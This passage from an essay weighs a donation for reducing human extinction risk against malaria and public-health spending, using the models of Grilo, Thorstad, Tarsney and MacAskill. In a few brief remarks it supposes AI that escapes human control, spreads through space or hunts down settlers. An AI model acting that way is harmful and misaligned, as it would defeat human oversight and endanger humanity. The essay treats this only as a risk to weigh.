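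The same distinction applies to hardship. Gottlieb discusses a scenario in which ten billion people live on Earth much as they do now, while two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems and 500,000 on Mars are even sicker. Average welfare is lower than if everyone had stayed on Earth. But if the settlers' lives are still worth living, the total view counts the settlements as an improvement.

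### Which futures become more likely

Even if the average future in which humanity survives is good, preventing extinction may add less value than that average. Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, argues that averting extinction mainly makes slightly better worlds more likely. For example, if people would otherwise have died out in 2049, the closest alternative is that they die out in 2050.

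A simple example shows how much this matters. If humanity survives this century, let there be an even chance that it dies out after another 100 billion lives and an even chance that it has a long future of 200 trillion. The average is about 100 trillion. A donation again lowers the chance of extinction this century by one in ten billion, and that probability has to go somewhere:

| Where the probability goes | Expected lives gained |
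|---|---|
| Split evenly between the short and long futures | 10,000 |
| All to the short future | 10 |

In the second case, malaria medicine does 25 times as much good as prevention. Prevention does more good only if the long future has a probability of at least 1.2%.

Grilo's own model allows for a continuous range of futures. He suggests that the change in a future's probability might shrink exponentially with its value, v. The contribution of futures of that value to the expected gain is then proportional to

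**v × e^(−v)**

Grilo measures v in lives. At v = 100, the expression is about 4 × 10^−42, and for a future of 10^52 lives it is effectively zero. Taken literally, the model also implies that prevention can't save the eight billion people now alive, which is clearly wrong, though Grilo offers the model only as an illustration. Replacing e^(−v) with e^(−v/L) fixes this. The donation then shifts probability to futures worth L lives on average, and it beats malaria medicine if L is above 2.5 trillion. But nobody has measured L, so the exponential curve doesn't help settle the question.

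The standard reply starts from a different formula. If p is the chance of extinction in the near future and U is the average value of the future if humanity gets through it, the expected value of everything afterwards is (1 − p) × U. Lowering p by a small amount dp, with U unchanged, therefore gives

**expected gain = dp × U**

In a comment on Grilo's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt asks readers to imagine a new danger with a 1% chance of ending the universe at once and no other effect. It would lower the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing it would raise that value by the same amount. Grilo agrees, but he thinks such a danger would be practically impossible to remove. His objection concerns how much risk reduction a dollar buys and does not affect the formula.

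Grilo and the reply differ on whether U stays the same. The reply assumes that people saved from extinction by an intervention would have the same chance of a long future as people who would have survived anyway. Grilo assumes that the people saved would have a far lower chance. His main evidence is that the measured effects of other interventions, such as health programmes, disappear within a few centuries at most.

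Cotton-Barratt answers that we are very bad at measuring longer-term effects, so the lack of examples proves little. He compares prevention to medical care at birth, which takes up about 0.0001% of a life but can add decades to it. Another commenter, Dan Keys, imagines many civilisations like ours. Some that flourish will have narrowly escaped extinction, so some that died out would presumably have flourished with better luck.

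The reply seems right for a sudden external danger. After people deflect an asteroid, the world is much as it would have been without the asteroid, and it is hard to see why its prospects would be worse. Grilo's objection is stronger when the cause of the danger remains. A treaty that stops one nuclear war may leave the weapons and the rivalry in place. MacAskill makes a milder version of this point, which he credits to Philip Trammell: a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated, so its future is probably worse than average. Fin Moorhouse adds that the measures needed to prevent extinction might rule out the best futures. These are good reasons to use a lower U for saved worlds, perhaps half or a tenth of the average, but in the example Grilo needs it to be less than a fortieth.

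### If someone else took our place

Human extinction would be a smaller loss if another species later did what humanity might have done. Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, compares the chance that humans survive in the long run with the chance that a new intelligent species evolves after us and survives, and believes the first is higher. If humans have a 50% chance of surviving, and a successor has a 20% chance of evolving and then a 50% chance of surviving, the successor's overall chance is 10%. The chance of a successor would then make up for a fifth of the expected loss from human extinction, provided its lives were as good as ours.

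Grilo is much more confident that a successor would appear. He estimates a 0.0513% chance that Earth would not fully recover from a repeat of the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. With a billion habitable years left, that corresponds to an average wait of about 132 million years for another species like us.

Whether such a short wait is realistic depends on how long intelligence usually takes to evolve, which is disputed. Genetic Literacy Project's *Is intelligent life a ‘once in a universe’ likelihood?* (2025) describes an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter made in 1983. Humans appeared after about five billion years, roughly half the lifetime of the Sun. If intelligence usually evolved within millions of years, it should have appeared much earlier. If it usually took about five billion, the speed of evolution would match the lifetime of a star for no obvious reason. Carter preferred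 a third possibility, that it usually takes far longer than stars last. Most planets would then never produce intelligence, and on the few that do, it must evolve before their star dies.

If the average wait is a trillion years, the chance of a successor in the next billion years is 0.1%. Some scientists reject Carter's conclusion. The Space Review's *Evolving intelligent life took billions of years* describes their proposal that life and Earth's surface changed together in a way that made humanlike intelligence more predictable. Even if they are right, humanlike intelligence would not necessarily evolve again within 132 million years.

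Aliens could also take our place if we died out. In *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025), Maxime Riché's best guess is that other civilisations would take 84% of the space humanity might have settled, and a more conservative model gives 64%. Both figures depend on evidential decision theory, an unusual way of making decisions that treats your choice as evidence about what exact copies of you are choosing in distant parts of the universe. A universe with many civilisations probably contains more such copies, so it counts for more in the decision, and aliens there would soon take the space we left. Under causal decision theory, which considers only what your action causes, Riché finds that aliens would recover little of what we lost.

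Even the higher figure makes little difference to the donor. If aliens would recover 84% of the value, survival is worth 16% as much, which reduces 10^27 lives in a settled Solar System to 1.6 × 10^26. Riché's figures matter more for choosing between kinds of prevention. A virus that kills everyone would leave the galaxy open to aliens, but an AI that escapes human control might itself spread through space and keep them out. Riché argues that if alien civilisations are about as good as ours, preventing extinction from pandemics or nuclear war becomes 84% less important relative to making sure that AI shares our values.

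Brauner and Grosse-Holz think an alien civilisation would probably be worse by our standards, because our values depend partly on human culture and human brains. This possibility matters most to people who expect human settlement of space to be bad. Someone who values human settlement at −100 and alien settlement at −150 should value extinction at −126 if aliens would take over 84% of the space humans would have settled. Human survival would then be bad, but better than extinction by 26.

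### Improving the future instead of securing it

MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays accept that survival is valuable but question whether it should be the main goal. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the expected value of the future as a product:

**expected value = Surviving × Flourishing**

Surviving is the chance that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is how good the future will be on average if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

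He thinks the chance of survival is above 80% but that a surviving future will be less than 10% as good as it could be. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. If the figures are 95% and 5%, the second gain is 361 times the first.

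The result depends on the claim that Flourishing is low. MacAskill argues that even a world without poverty, disease or war, which might seem close to ideal, could be far worse than the best one possible. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare reaching a near-ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island. A ship is more likely to arrive if the island is large and close, if the navigation is good, or if the ship can send out smaller boats. They think the island is small, partly because the value of a future may depend on several factors multiplied together, such as how many beings live in it and how well it treats them. A future that scores 63% on each of five such factors would have only about 10% of the possible value.

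The ratio falls from 36 to 4 if Flourishing is 50% and Surviving is 80%, and to 1 if both are 80%. Nobody knows how to measure Flourishing, and people who disagree about what makes a life good will also disagree about how far the future is likely to fall short of the best.

The ratio of 36 compares complete solutions, which no donor can buy. For small changes, MacAskill's figures make one percentage point of Flourishing worth eight times as much as one percentage point of Surviving. Money spent on Flourishing does more good if it buys more than an eighth as many points as the same money would buy for Surviving. He suggests work to stop small groups from seizing power with advanced AI, to give AI systems good values, and to decide in advance who may claim resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. He thinks the strongest objection to his view is that such work might not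 succeed, and he claims only that the two goals have roughly similar priority.

None of this strengthens the case for malaria medicine. A future that is 10% as good as it could be may still contain trillions of lives as good as the best lives today, and the expected-value formula would count them all in full. If MacAskill is right, the donor's million dollars has another possible use. Its potential benefit is at least as large as that of preventing extinction, but there is even less evidence about what the money would achieve.

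## How danger in later centuries cuts the value of surviving this one

The estimate of 100 trillion future lives on Earth assumes ten billion people a century for 10,000 centuries. A donation that helps humanity survive this century does not by itself reduce the danger in the other 9,999. If the danger stays high, a later catastrophe will probably end humanity long before most of those people are born, and the donation will have given humanity only a few more centuries.

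In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad calculates how much danger in later centuries reduces the value of surviving this one. He accepts expected value and the total view for the sake of argument. He argues against people who believe both that existential risk is very high, say 20% this century, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. He thinks the first belief undermines the second.

### A constant risk in every century

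Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which he first extended in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also has the same chance of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

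**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r**

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth this century's v plus the v(1 − r)/r still to come, which adds up to v/r. The gain is

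**fr × v/r = fv**

If every century carries the same risk of extinction, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. Removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

### Why more danger can make prevention less valuable

Halving a risk of 20% may be much harder than halving one of 2%, so it may be fairer to compare equal absolute reductions. If f is the absolute reduction, the gain is fv/r. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is then worth 0.05v, while lowering it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v, ten times as much.

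The reason is that r stands for two things. A high risk this century gives a donor more to prevent, but a high risk in later centuries shortens the future that survival makes possible. With a separate number for each, the gain from a relative cut f in this century's risk is

**f × (risk this century ÷ risk in each later century) × v**

If this century's risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth is worth 0.1v when later centuries are just as dangerous, 1v when their risk is 2%, and 100v when it is 0.02%. The case for prevention is therefore stronger if the risk is high only in this century, and weaker if it stays high in later ones. But people who think the risk is high now usually blame new technology, and Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be more powerful still, so belief in high risk now tends to go with belief in high risk later.

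To apply this to the donor, let v be ten billion lives. The table uses four figures for how far one million dollars lowers this century's risk:

| Estimate of the risk reduction | Lives saved if risk is always 20% a century | Prevention beats malaria medicine if the constant risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, health systems: 1 in 550 billion | 0.09 | 1 in 14,000 a century |
| Invented example: 1 in 10 billion | 5 | 1 in 250 |
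| Lewis, extinction in general: 1 in 1 billion | 50 | 1 in 25 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI: 1 in 100 million | 500 | 2 in 5 |

The hypothetical donation saved 10,000 lives on the cautious estimate of the future population. It saves only six if Ord's one-in-six risk applies to every century, and about 78 if the superforecasters' much lower risk does. Both are well below the 250 lives that malaria medicine saves. With the AI figure, the donation still does better than malaria medicine at 20%. It breaks even with only 25 billion future lives, so the result doesn't depend on humanity lasting very long.

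### Growing populations and lasting protection

Later centuries may hold more people, with better lives. Thorstad considers futures in which the Nth century is worth N, N² or N³ times as much as this one. The last is roughly what a civilisation would achieve by settling space in every direction at a steady speed, since the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. The table shows what a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth at different levels of r:

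| Growth in value | Gain from a relative cut f | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | fv/r | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth raises the value of prevention at every level of risk, but raises it most when the risk is low. Increasing the risk from 0.2% to 20% divides the value of prevention by 100 if growth is linear and by about 11,000 if it is quadratic.

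Exponential growth in value can offset even a high risk. If value grows by at least 25% a century, or about 0.22% a year, the growth makes up for a constant 20% risk per century and the expected value becomes infinite. Thorstad answers that nothing grows exponentially forever. Income per person rising by 2.1% a year from today's $12,000 would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

Early growth can matter even if it doesn't last forever, though. Suppose people fill the Solar System after ten centuries, with Newberry's 10^19 lives a century, and the risk stays at 20% a century. Humanity would then last only about four more centuries on average, but the expected number of lives would be about 4 × 10^18, some 40,000 times the cautious estimate. If filling the Solar System takes 100 centuries instead, humanity has about a one-in-five-billion chance of surviving until then, and settlement adds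 only about eight billion expected lives. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that even a space civilisation that was sure to destroy itself within 10,000 years could create enormous value first.

Donors might also hope to reduce risk for longer than a century, perhaps by founding institutions that last. In the constant-risk model, removing all risk for N centuries is worth Nv. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century forever is worth

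**f/(1 − f) × v/r**

At a risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of v, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. The value grows without limit as the cut approaches 100%, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could eliminate the risk for all time. He also doubts that institutions founded today, or their successors, will still be reducing risk millions of years from now.

### Three mistakes in earlier estimates

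Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that well-known estimates leave out later dangers and overstate future populations. One mistake is to confuse the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk in a single century. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years, or 10^16 lives in all. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would be worth at least 100 million lives.

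That is right if the reduction adds a one-in-100-million chance of humanity lasting the full billion years. But if the risk is the same every century, it must be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting so long. That is nearly 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate of one in six. If every century has a 20% risk and someone lowers only this century's risk by one in 100 million, the gain is 50 lives.

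Another mistake is to study one danger as if there were no others. In one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models, their $250 billion programme against pandemics costs $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. Thorstad adds the other dangers, bringing the total risk to 20% a century. The cost then rises to $7,100 to $20,000 if the programme works in every century, and to $35,000 to $100,000 if it works only in this one. His near-term benchmark is about $100. Even with a total risk of 1%, the programme costs at least $1,800 for each year of life if it works only in this century.

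The population also may not grow to fill the space available. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, even if no catastrophe occurs. If 25 billion more people live, the hypothetical donation would save 2.5 lives.

Families with many children could eventually become a larger share of the population, or technology could make raising children easier. Thorstad doubts that either would reverse the decline, because birth rates are also falling fast in the groups that have the most children, and washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop the decline. These are good reasons to expect a smaller population in a few centuries, but much weaker reasons to expect one over the next million years. Even a 10% chance that the population settles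 at ten billion for as long as the cautious estimate assumes adds ten trillion expected lives.

Settlers who do expand may do so slowly. Thorstad supposes that each colony grows for 1,000 years before sending people to another star five light years away, which is twenty times slower than expanding at a tenth of the speed of light. With this slower expansion, prevention beats the near-term programme in Tarsney's model of settlement only if extinction risk is below 0.145% a century, down from 1.34%.

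### A short time of perils

The strongest results against prevention depend on the danger continuing. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they gain the power to destroy themselves, and that some learn to control that power and survive. Thorstad models this as N centuries with a high risk r, followed by a permanently low risk s. A relative cut f in this century's risk is then worth

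**fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s**

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than fv. The second is the gain from reaching safety. It multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. For a 10% cut in a 20% risk, the formula gives:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
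|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The text of Thorstad's draft gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16v.

Prevention therefore has a very high value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year, and who can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The person in danger for a weekend has a 64% chance of surviving and should put a lot of effort into improving that chance. The person in danger for a year has less than a one-in-10^35 chance and would do better to enjoy the time left.

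### Wisdom and wealth

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its power. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect prejudice to recede and people to get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad says these hopes lack detail. He examines unity and patience, two of the virtues Ord wants civilisation to acquire.

A world government would represent twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, and only about six times as many as China or India. Thorstad infers that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge, which is far less than the factor by which risk must fall. But this estimate covers only how much a government cares about the risk. A united world would also have less reason to fight a nuclear war or race to build dangerous weapons, and that effect is not obviously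 limited to a factor of twenty. His point about patience is harder to answer. Some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, but voters may reject any system much more patient than they are.

Thorstad thinks one of the best arguments for lasting safety is an economic model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020. It divides the economy into a sector that produces consumption, C, and another that produces safety, H. Each sector's output depends on its technology and its number of workers. The risk at any time is

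**δ × C^ε ÷ H^β**

where δ, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are both 1, doubling consumption while increasing safety tenfold cuts the risk by 80%. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying. The best policy is then to move workers and research from consumption to safety. Risk may rise for several centuries, but under a range of assumptions it then falls exponentially towards zero. Economists have proposed a similar curve for pollution, which gets worse as a poor country grows and improves once it is rich.

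How quickly extinction risk falls matters a great deal. If the risk starts at 20% per century and halves every century, humanity has about a 65% chance of never going extinct from it, and can expect to survive about 6,500 of the next 10,000 centuries. If the risk instead falls from one in five to one in six, then one in seven, and so on, it drops below 1% after about 100 centuries, but humanity can expect to survive only about 31 of the 10,000.

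Thorstad's main objection is that people who fear extinction worry most about engineered diseases and AI, which come from advances in technology, rather than about consumption. Replacing consumption with technology in the equation isn't a simple fix, because technology also produces safety and Aschenbrenner's proofs don't cover that case. Some safety technology is itself dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes developing asteroid deflection because it could be used as a weapon.

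The model also describes what societies should do, but they may not do it. Each country pays the full cost of its own safety measures while the rest of the world gets most of the benefit, so countries tend to spend too little. The model therefore shows that growing wealth could pay for lasting safety, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting people to spend the money that way.

### AI as a route to safety

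Thorstad mentions in a note that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk, but he sets the possibility aside as too complicated for his paper. This is a large omission, because AI could meet both of his conditions by ending the dangerous period within decades and keeping the risk far lower than human institutions can. People may also face part of the danger from AI only once. If they build very powerful AI that reliably does what they want, it could help keep later systems safe, whereas nuclear weapons remain a threat for as long as they exist.

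The research organisation Rethink Priorities examines a strong version of this hope, which combines four claims. The first is that existential risk is high now and people can reduce it. The second is that AI with the right goals would make the risk very low and keep it there. The third is that the future would then be long, large and good, and the fourth is that we have an overwhelming moral reason to bring that future about.

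The report breaks these claims into 18 premises without estimating their probabilities. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all 18 are true would be 15%. At 80% each, it would be 1.8%. Rethink Priorities thinks a low credence is reasonable, and that donors who rely on this version alone must be comfortable acting on a chance of less than 1%. The report also quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state.

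Rethink Priorities acknowledges that some of the premises may be unnecessary, such as the premise that AI with the right goals is much harder to build than AI with the wrong ones. If that is false, humanity is more likely to reach safety, though a donor also has less danger to prevent. Multiplying all 18 probabilities would therefore understate the chance of lasting safety. It is harder to know whether any system, human or artificial, could keep risk low for a million years.

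### Space settlement as protection

A single asteroid or volcanic eruption is very unlikely to destroy settlements on several planets. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, out of a total risk of one in six. Even if settling space removed all the natural risk, the total would hardly change. To reduce it much, settlement would also have to protect people from dangers of their own making.

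Suppose there are ten settlements, each with an independent 20% chance of destruction every century. The chance that all ten fail in the same century is about one in ten million. But if there is also a 1% chance each century of a catastrophe that reaches every settlement, the risk of extinction is about 1% per century, however many more settlements people build. Ord thinks AI with the wrong goals is a danger of this kind, because it would probably affect every planet if it affected one. War, disease and tyranny could spread too, though less reliably.

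*Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that some settlements would escape. People might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and cut off communication with everyone else. A hostile AI could not use messages to harm settlements that don't receive them. War between distant settlements would be slow and usually pointless. If there were enough settlements, only a few would need to survive for humanity to have a long future.

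A commenter replies that an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could send a machine after the settlers, and that this would be easier than sending the settlers had been. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and a settlement there would be much more fragile than Earth. Distance is more likely to protect settlements around other stars, because attackers would take far longer to reach them. But Thorstad expects humanity to take many millennia to spread that widely, and at a risk of 20% a century, its chance of surviving 50 centuries is about one in 70,000.

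Sealed refuges on Earth could provide some of the same protection sooner. Nick D and Rob S (2019), in *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, conclude that refuges and space colonies offer similar protection, though colonies do better in a few cases, such as an attack by hostile AI. They estimate that a refuge for 4,000 families would cost about $1 billion to build, or $250,000 per family. Transport alone for a Martian colony of that size would cost $1.6 billion to $160 billion, based on Elon Musk's estimates for a larger one.

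Even a refuge on Earth is hard to keep running. In the early 1990s, eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed structure in Arizona. Over 16 months the oxygen in its air fell from 20.9% to 14.5%, and staff outside had to pump in more. Settlers on Mars would have nobody outside to help them. A refuge also protects people only if they are inside it when the catastrophe comes, and governments could easily close one after a few quiet decades. A space colony would be harder to abandon because bringing everyone home would cost so much.

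### A 10% chance of lasting safety

The expected-value argument doesn't require confidence in any of these routes. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell says that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. On this view, to defeat the argument Thorstad would have to show that lasting safety is almost impossible, not just unlikely.

Suppose a donor gives a 10% credence to two dangerous centuries followed by lasting safety, and 90% to a 20% risk in every century. If the later risk in the safe future is 0.01%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth

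**(0.1 × 160v) + (0.9 × 0.1v) ≈ 16v**

This is a tenth of what it would be worth if safety were certain to follow, but 160 times what it would be worth if the danger were certain to continue. For the invented donation, the result depends on how safe the later centuries are:

| Later risk per century | Lives saved if safety follows | Lives saved with a 10% credence | Credence needed to beat malaria medicine |
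|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 13 | Impossible |
| 0.1% | 801 | 85 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 8,001 | 805 | 3.1% |
| 0.001% | 80,001 | 8,005 | 0.3% |

A 10% credence is therefore enough if the later risk is 0.01% but not if it is 0.1%. *Contra Thorstad* makes a larger deduction, dividing the value of prevention by 100. Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after avoiding one catastrophe. The deduction hardly matters if we start from his figure of 10^52 future lives. But it reduces the cautious estimate of 100 trillion to one trillion, and the hypothetical donation then saves 100 lives, fewer than malaria medicine would. For a donation with an effect this size, the reply easily succeeds if the estimate of future lives includes space settlement, but it can fail otherwise.

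In an exchange about his earlier paper, Thorstad agrees that even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting safety can give prevention astronomical value on many assumptions, but he wants to count doubts about lasting safety alongside other doubts. Someone who thinks prevention is 10^15 times better than the alternative might divide that by 100,000 for doubts about safety, by ten for doubts about morality and by ten again in case the future is bad. Prevention would still be 100 million times better, but a few more deductions of this kind could remove the advantage. On the cautious estimate, the hypothetical donation starts out only forty times as good as malaria medicine, so much smaller deductions would remove its advantage.

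He also considers a less perfect kind of safety, in which the later risk is 0.01% in most centuries but returns to 20% in one century out of every hundred. Humanity can then expect about 480 more centuries instead of 10,000. If the donor has a 10% credence in this kind of safety, the donation saves about 43 lives.

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad objects to giving lasting safety a credence of 1% or 10% without a substantial argument. The strong version of this claim requires that risk is startlingly high today, falls by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and never rises again for perhaps a billion years. He compares this to his invented hypothesis that everyone in the future will have to listen to Christmas carols forever, which he would give a probability below 10^−100. He thinks strong claims about the distant future should start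 with very low probabilities until someone supports them.

Yetter-Chappell replies that lasting safety is far more credible than endless carols. He adds that he was explaining how expected value works, and that Thorstad had called the arguments for lasting safety inconclusive without showing that its probability was negligible. That seems a fair description of Thorstad's paper. People have reasons to reduce existential risk and may gain much better tools for doing so, while nobody has a reason to impose carols on everyone forever.

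Thorstad is right that giving credence to a future fall in risk needs an argument, but so does expecting risk to stay high. Natural risks have been low for at least 2,000 centuries, so a 20% risk in every future century would also be new, and it would have to persist however much people learned about preventing it. The past gives no direct evidence for either future, and a donor unsure which to expect should give some weight to both.

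## One million dollars compared on a settled Earth and in a settled galaxy

A donor who gives some weight to both safe and dangerous futures has to combine them with every other input. Tarsney does this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, comparing $1 million spent on public health in poor countries with $1 million spent on preventing existential catastrophe, for example through research on new pandemics. He uses expected value and the total view, and when he has to guess a figure, he usually picks one that favours public health.

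The public health gift produces 10,000 healthy life-years. Tarsney bases this figure on GiveWell's 2021 estimate that vitamin A saves a life for about $3,000. At that rate, $1 million saves 333 lives, and he counts 30 healthy years for each.

The prevention gift raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10^-14, a deliberately low figure he derives from humanity's total working hours. He counts only the good that comes after that period. With a risk reduction this small, counting the people who live during it would add only about 0.12 of a healthy year, so leaving them out hardly changes the result.

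### Nullifying events

Even if the gift saves humanity, its effect can end later in two ways. A war, an engineered disease or a cosmic accident could destroy the civilisation the gift saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. After either kind of event, the world is the same whether or not the donor gave the money. These are nullifying events, and Tarsney assumes they happen at a constant average rate of r per year.

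The chance that no such event has happened after t years is e^(−rt). At one event per 10,000 years, it is 90% after 1,000 years, 37% after 10,000 and about 0.005% after 100,000. Multiplying future value by this chance has the same effect as applying an economist's discount rate, but it doesn't treat later lives as less important. A healthy year 50,000 years from now counts in full if it depends on the gift, and r only lowers the chance that it does.

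Economists have reached the same result in a different way. In the model from *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a family whose births always replace its deaths should discount its future at exactly the rate of human extinction. *Forecast for the Next Eon*, a paper on the long-term fate of intelligent life, similarly weights the future population at each moment by the existential risk up to that moment.

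Tarsney finds r, the combined rate of catastrophes and replacements, the hardest input to estimate. He thinks that catastrophes will happen at most once per 100 years on average and replacements at most once per million years, but he can't rule out an r of 10^-20 a year or less. One reason is that a study he cites found plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise in the universe that differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. He therefore leaves r unspecified and calculates how low it must be for prevention to have the higher expected value.

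### If humanity stays on Earth

In the simpler model, Earth produces the same value every year, V, for as long as civilisation survives. Tarsney sets V at six billion healthy life-years and ends the count after 500 million years (T), when the Sun may make Earth uninhabitable. If p is the risk reduction, then

**expected gain = p × V × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = p × V × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r**

We can check the threshold by hand. Multiplying 2 × 10^-14 by six billion gives 0.00012 healthy years, or about one hour of healthy life for each year the gift's effect lasts. At that rate, it would take 83 million years to reach 10,000 healthy years. A nullifying event with annual rate r takes 1/r years to arrive on average, so prevention does more good only if r is below one in 83 million, or about 1.2 in 100 million. We can ignore the term in brackets because it is very close to 1 at this value of r.

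This threshold is very hard to meet. A typical mammal species has about a one-in-560,000 chance of dying out each year, nearly 150 times the permitted rate. The chance of replacement alone might be too high, even if humanity's successors never faced another catastrophe. Grilo's average wait of 132 million years for another species like us would account for almost two thirds of the permitted rate. Even if no nullifying event ever happened, prevention would do only six times as much good as public health over the whole 500 million years.

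But the threshold rises in proportion to the risk reduction and to the value of life on Earth, and Tarsney has kept both low. He also tries a risk reduction of 10^-10, the same one in ten billion as the invented donation, and supposes that a future civilisation produces 100 times as much value as Earth does now, through more people or better lives. Prevention then wins if r is below

**10^-10 × (6 × 10^11) ÷ 10,000 = 0.006 a year**

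That allows a 45% chance of a nullifying event every century, which Tarsney considers a realistic limit even for a civilisation on a single planet. Todd's estimate of the risk reduction, 10^-7, would raise the threshold to 6% a year without any increase in the value of life on Earth. So the Earth-only model favours public health mainly because it assumes a risk reduction that Tarsney himself believes is far too low.

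### If humanity settles the galaxy

In the second model, settlers leave Earth a thousand years from now and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars they have reached grows with the cube of time. The expected gain becomes

**p × ∫₀ᵀ (V + v × n(st)) × e^(−rt) dt**

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance of surviving the next thousand years | 2 × 10^-14 |
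| V | Healthy life-years on Earth each year | 6 billion |
| v | Healthy life-years around each settled star each year | 300 million |
| s | Speed of settlement, in light years per year | 0.1 |
| n(st) | Number of stars within st light years of Earth | 2.2 × 10^-5 per cubic light year in the Milky Way, 2.9 × 10^-10 beyond it |
| T | Time until the last stars burn out | 10^14 years |
| r | Nullifying events per year | Left open |

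The figure for v is modest because it assumes that people live on planets at familiar densities, with far fewer people around an average star than on Earth today.

While the settlers are still inside the Milky Way, their stars add approximately

**p × v × 8πds³ ÷ r⁴**

where d is the number of stars per cubic light year. For this to equal 10,000 healthy years, r must be about 1.35 in 10,000 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. Below that rate, prevention wins.

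The fourth power explains why r matters so much. Halving it gives settlers about twice as long before the first nullifying event. In twice the time they reach eight times as many stars, and they live there for twice as many years, so the gain is 16 times larger. The table shows how much good prevention does as a multiple of the public health gift:

| Nullifying events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the galaxy |
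|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 in a million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million years | 1.2 | 449 billion |

Tarsney's text gives 4.39 trillion for the last figure, but his formula matches the 449 billion in his table. The gains grow more slowly in the last two rows because settlers reach the edge of the Milky Way after 1.3 million years, and stars are about 76,000 times sparser beyond it.

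Neither threshold depends much on the choice of health programme. The 250 lives that malaria medicine saves are worth 7,500 healthy years at Tarsney's rate. Using this figure as the benchmark raises the threshold from 1.2 to 1.6 in 100 million on Earth, and from 1.35 to 1.45 in 10,000 with settlement. Starting settlement 500 years later lowers the settlement threshold only slightly, to 1.33 in 10,000, according to a note in Tarsney.

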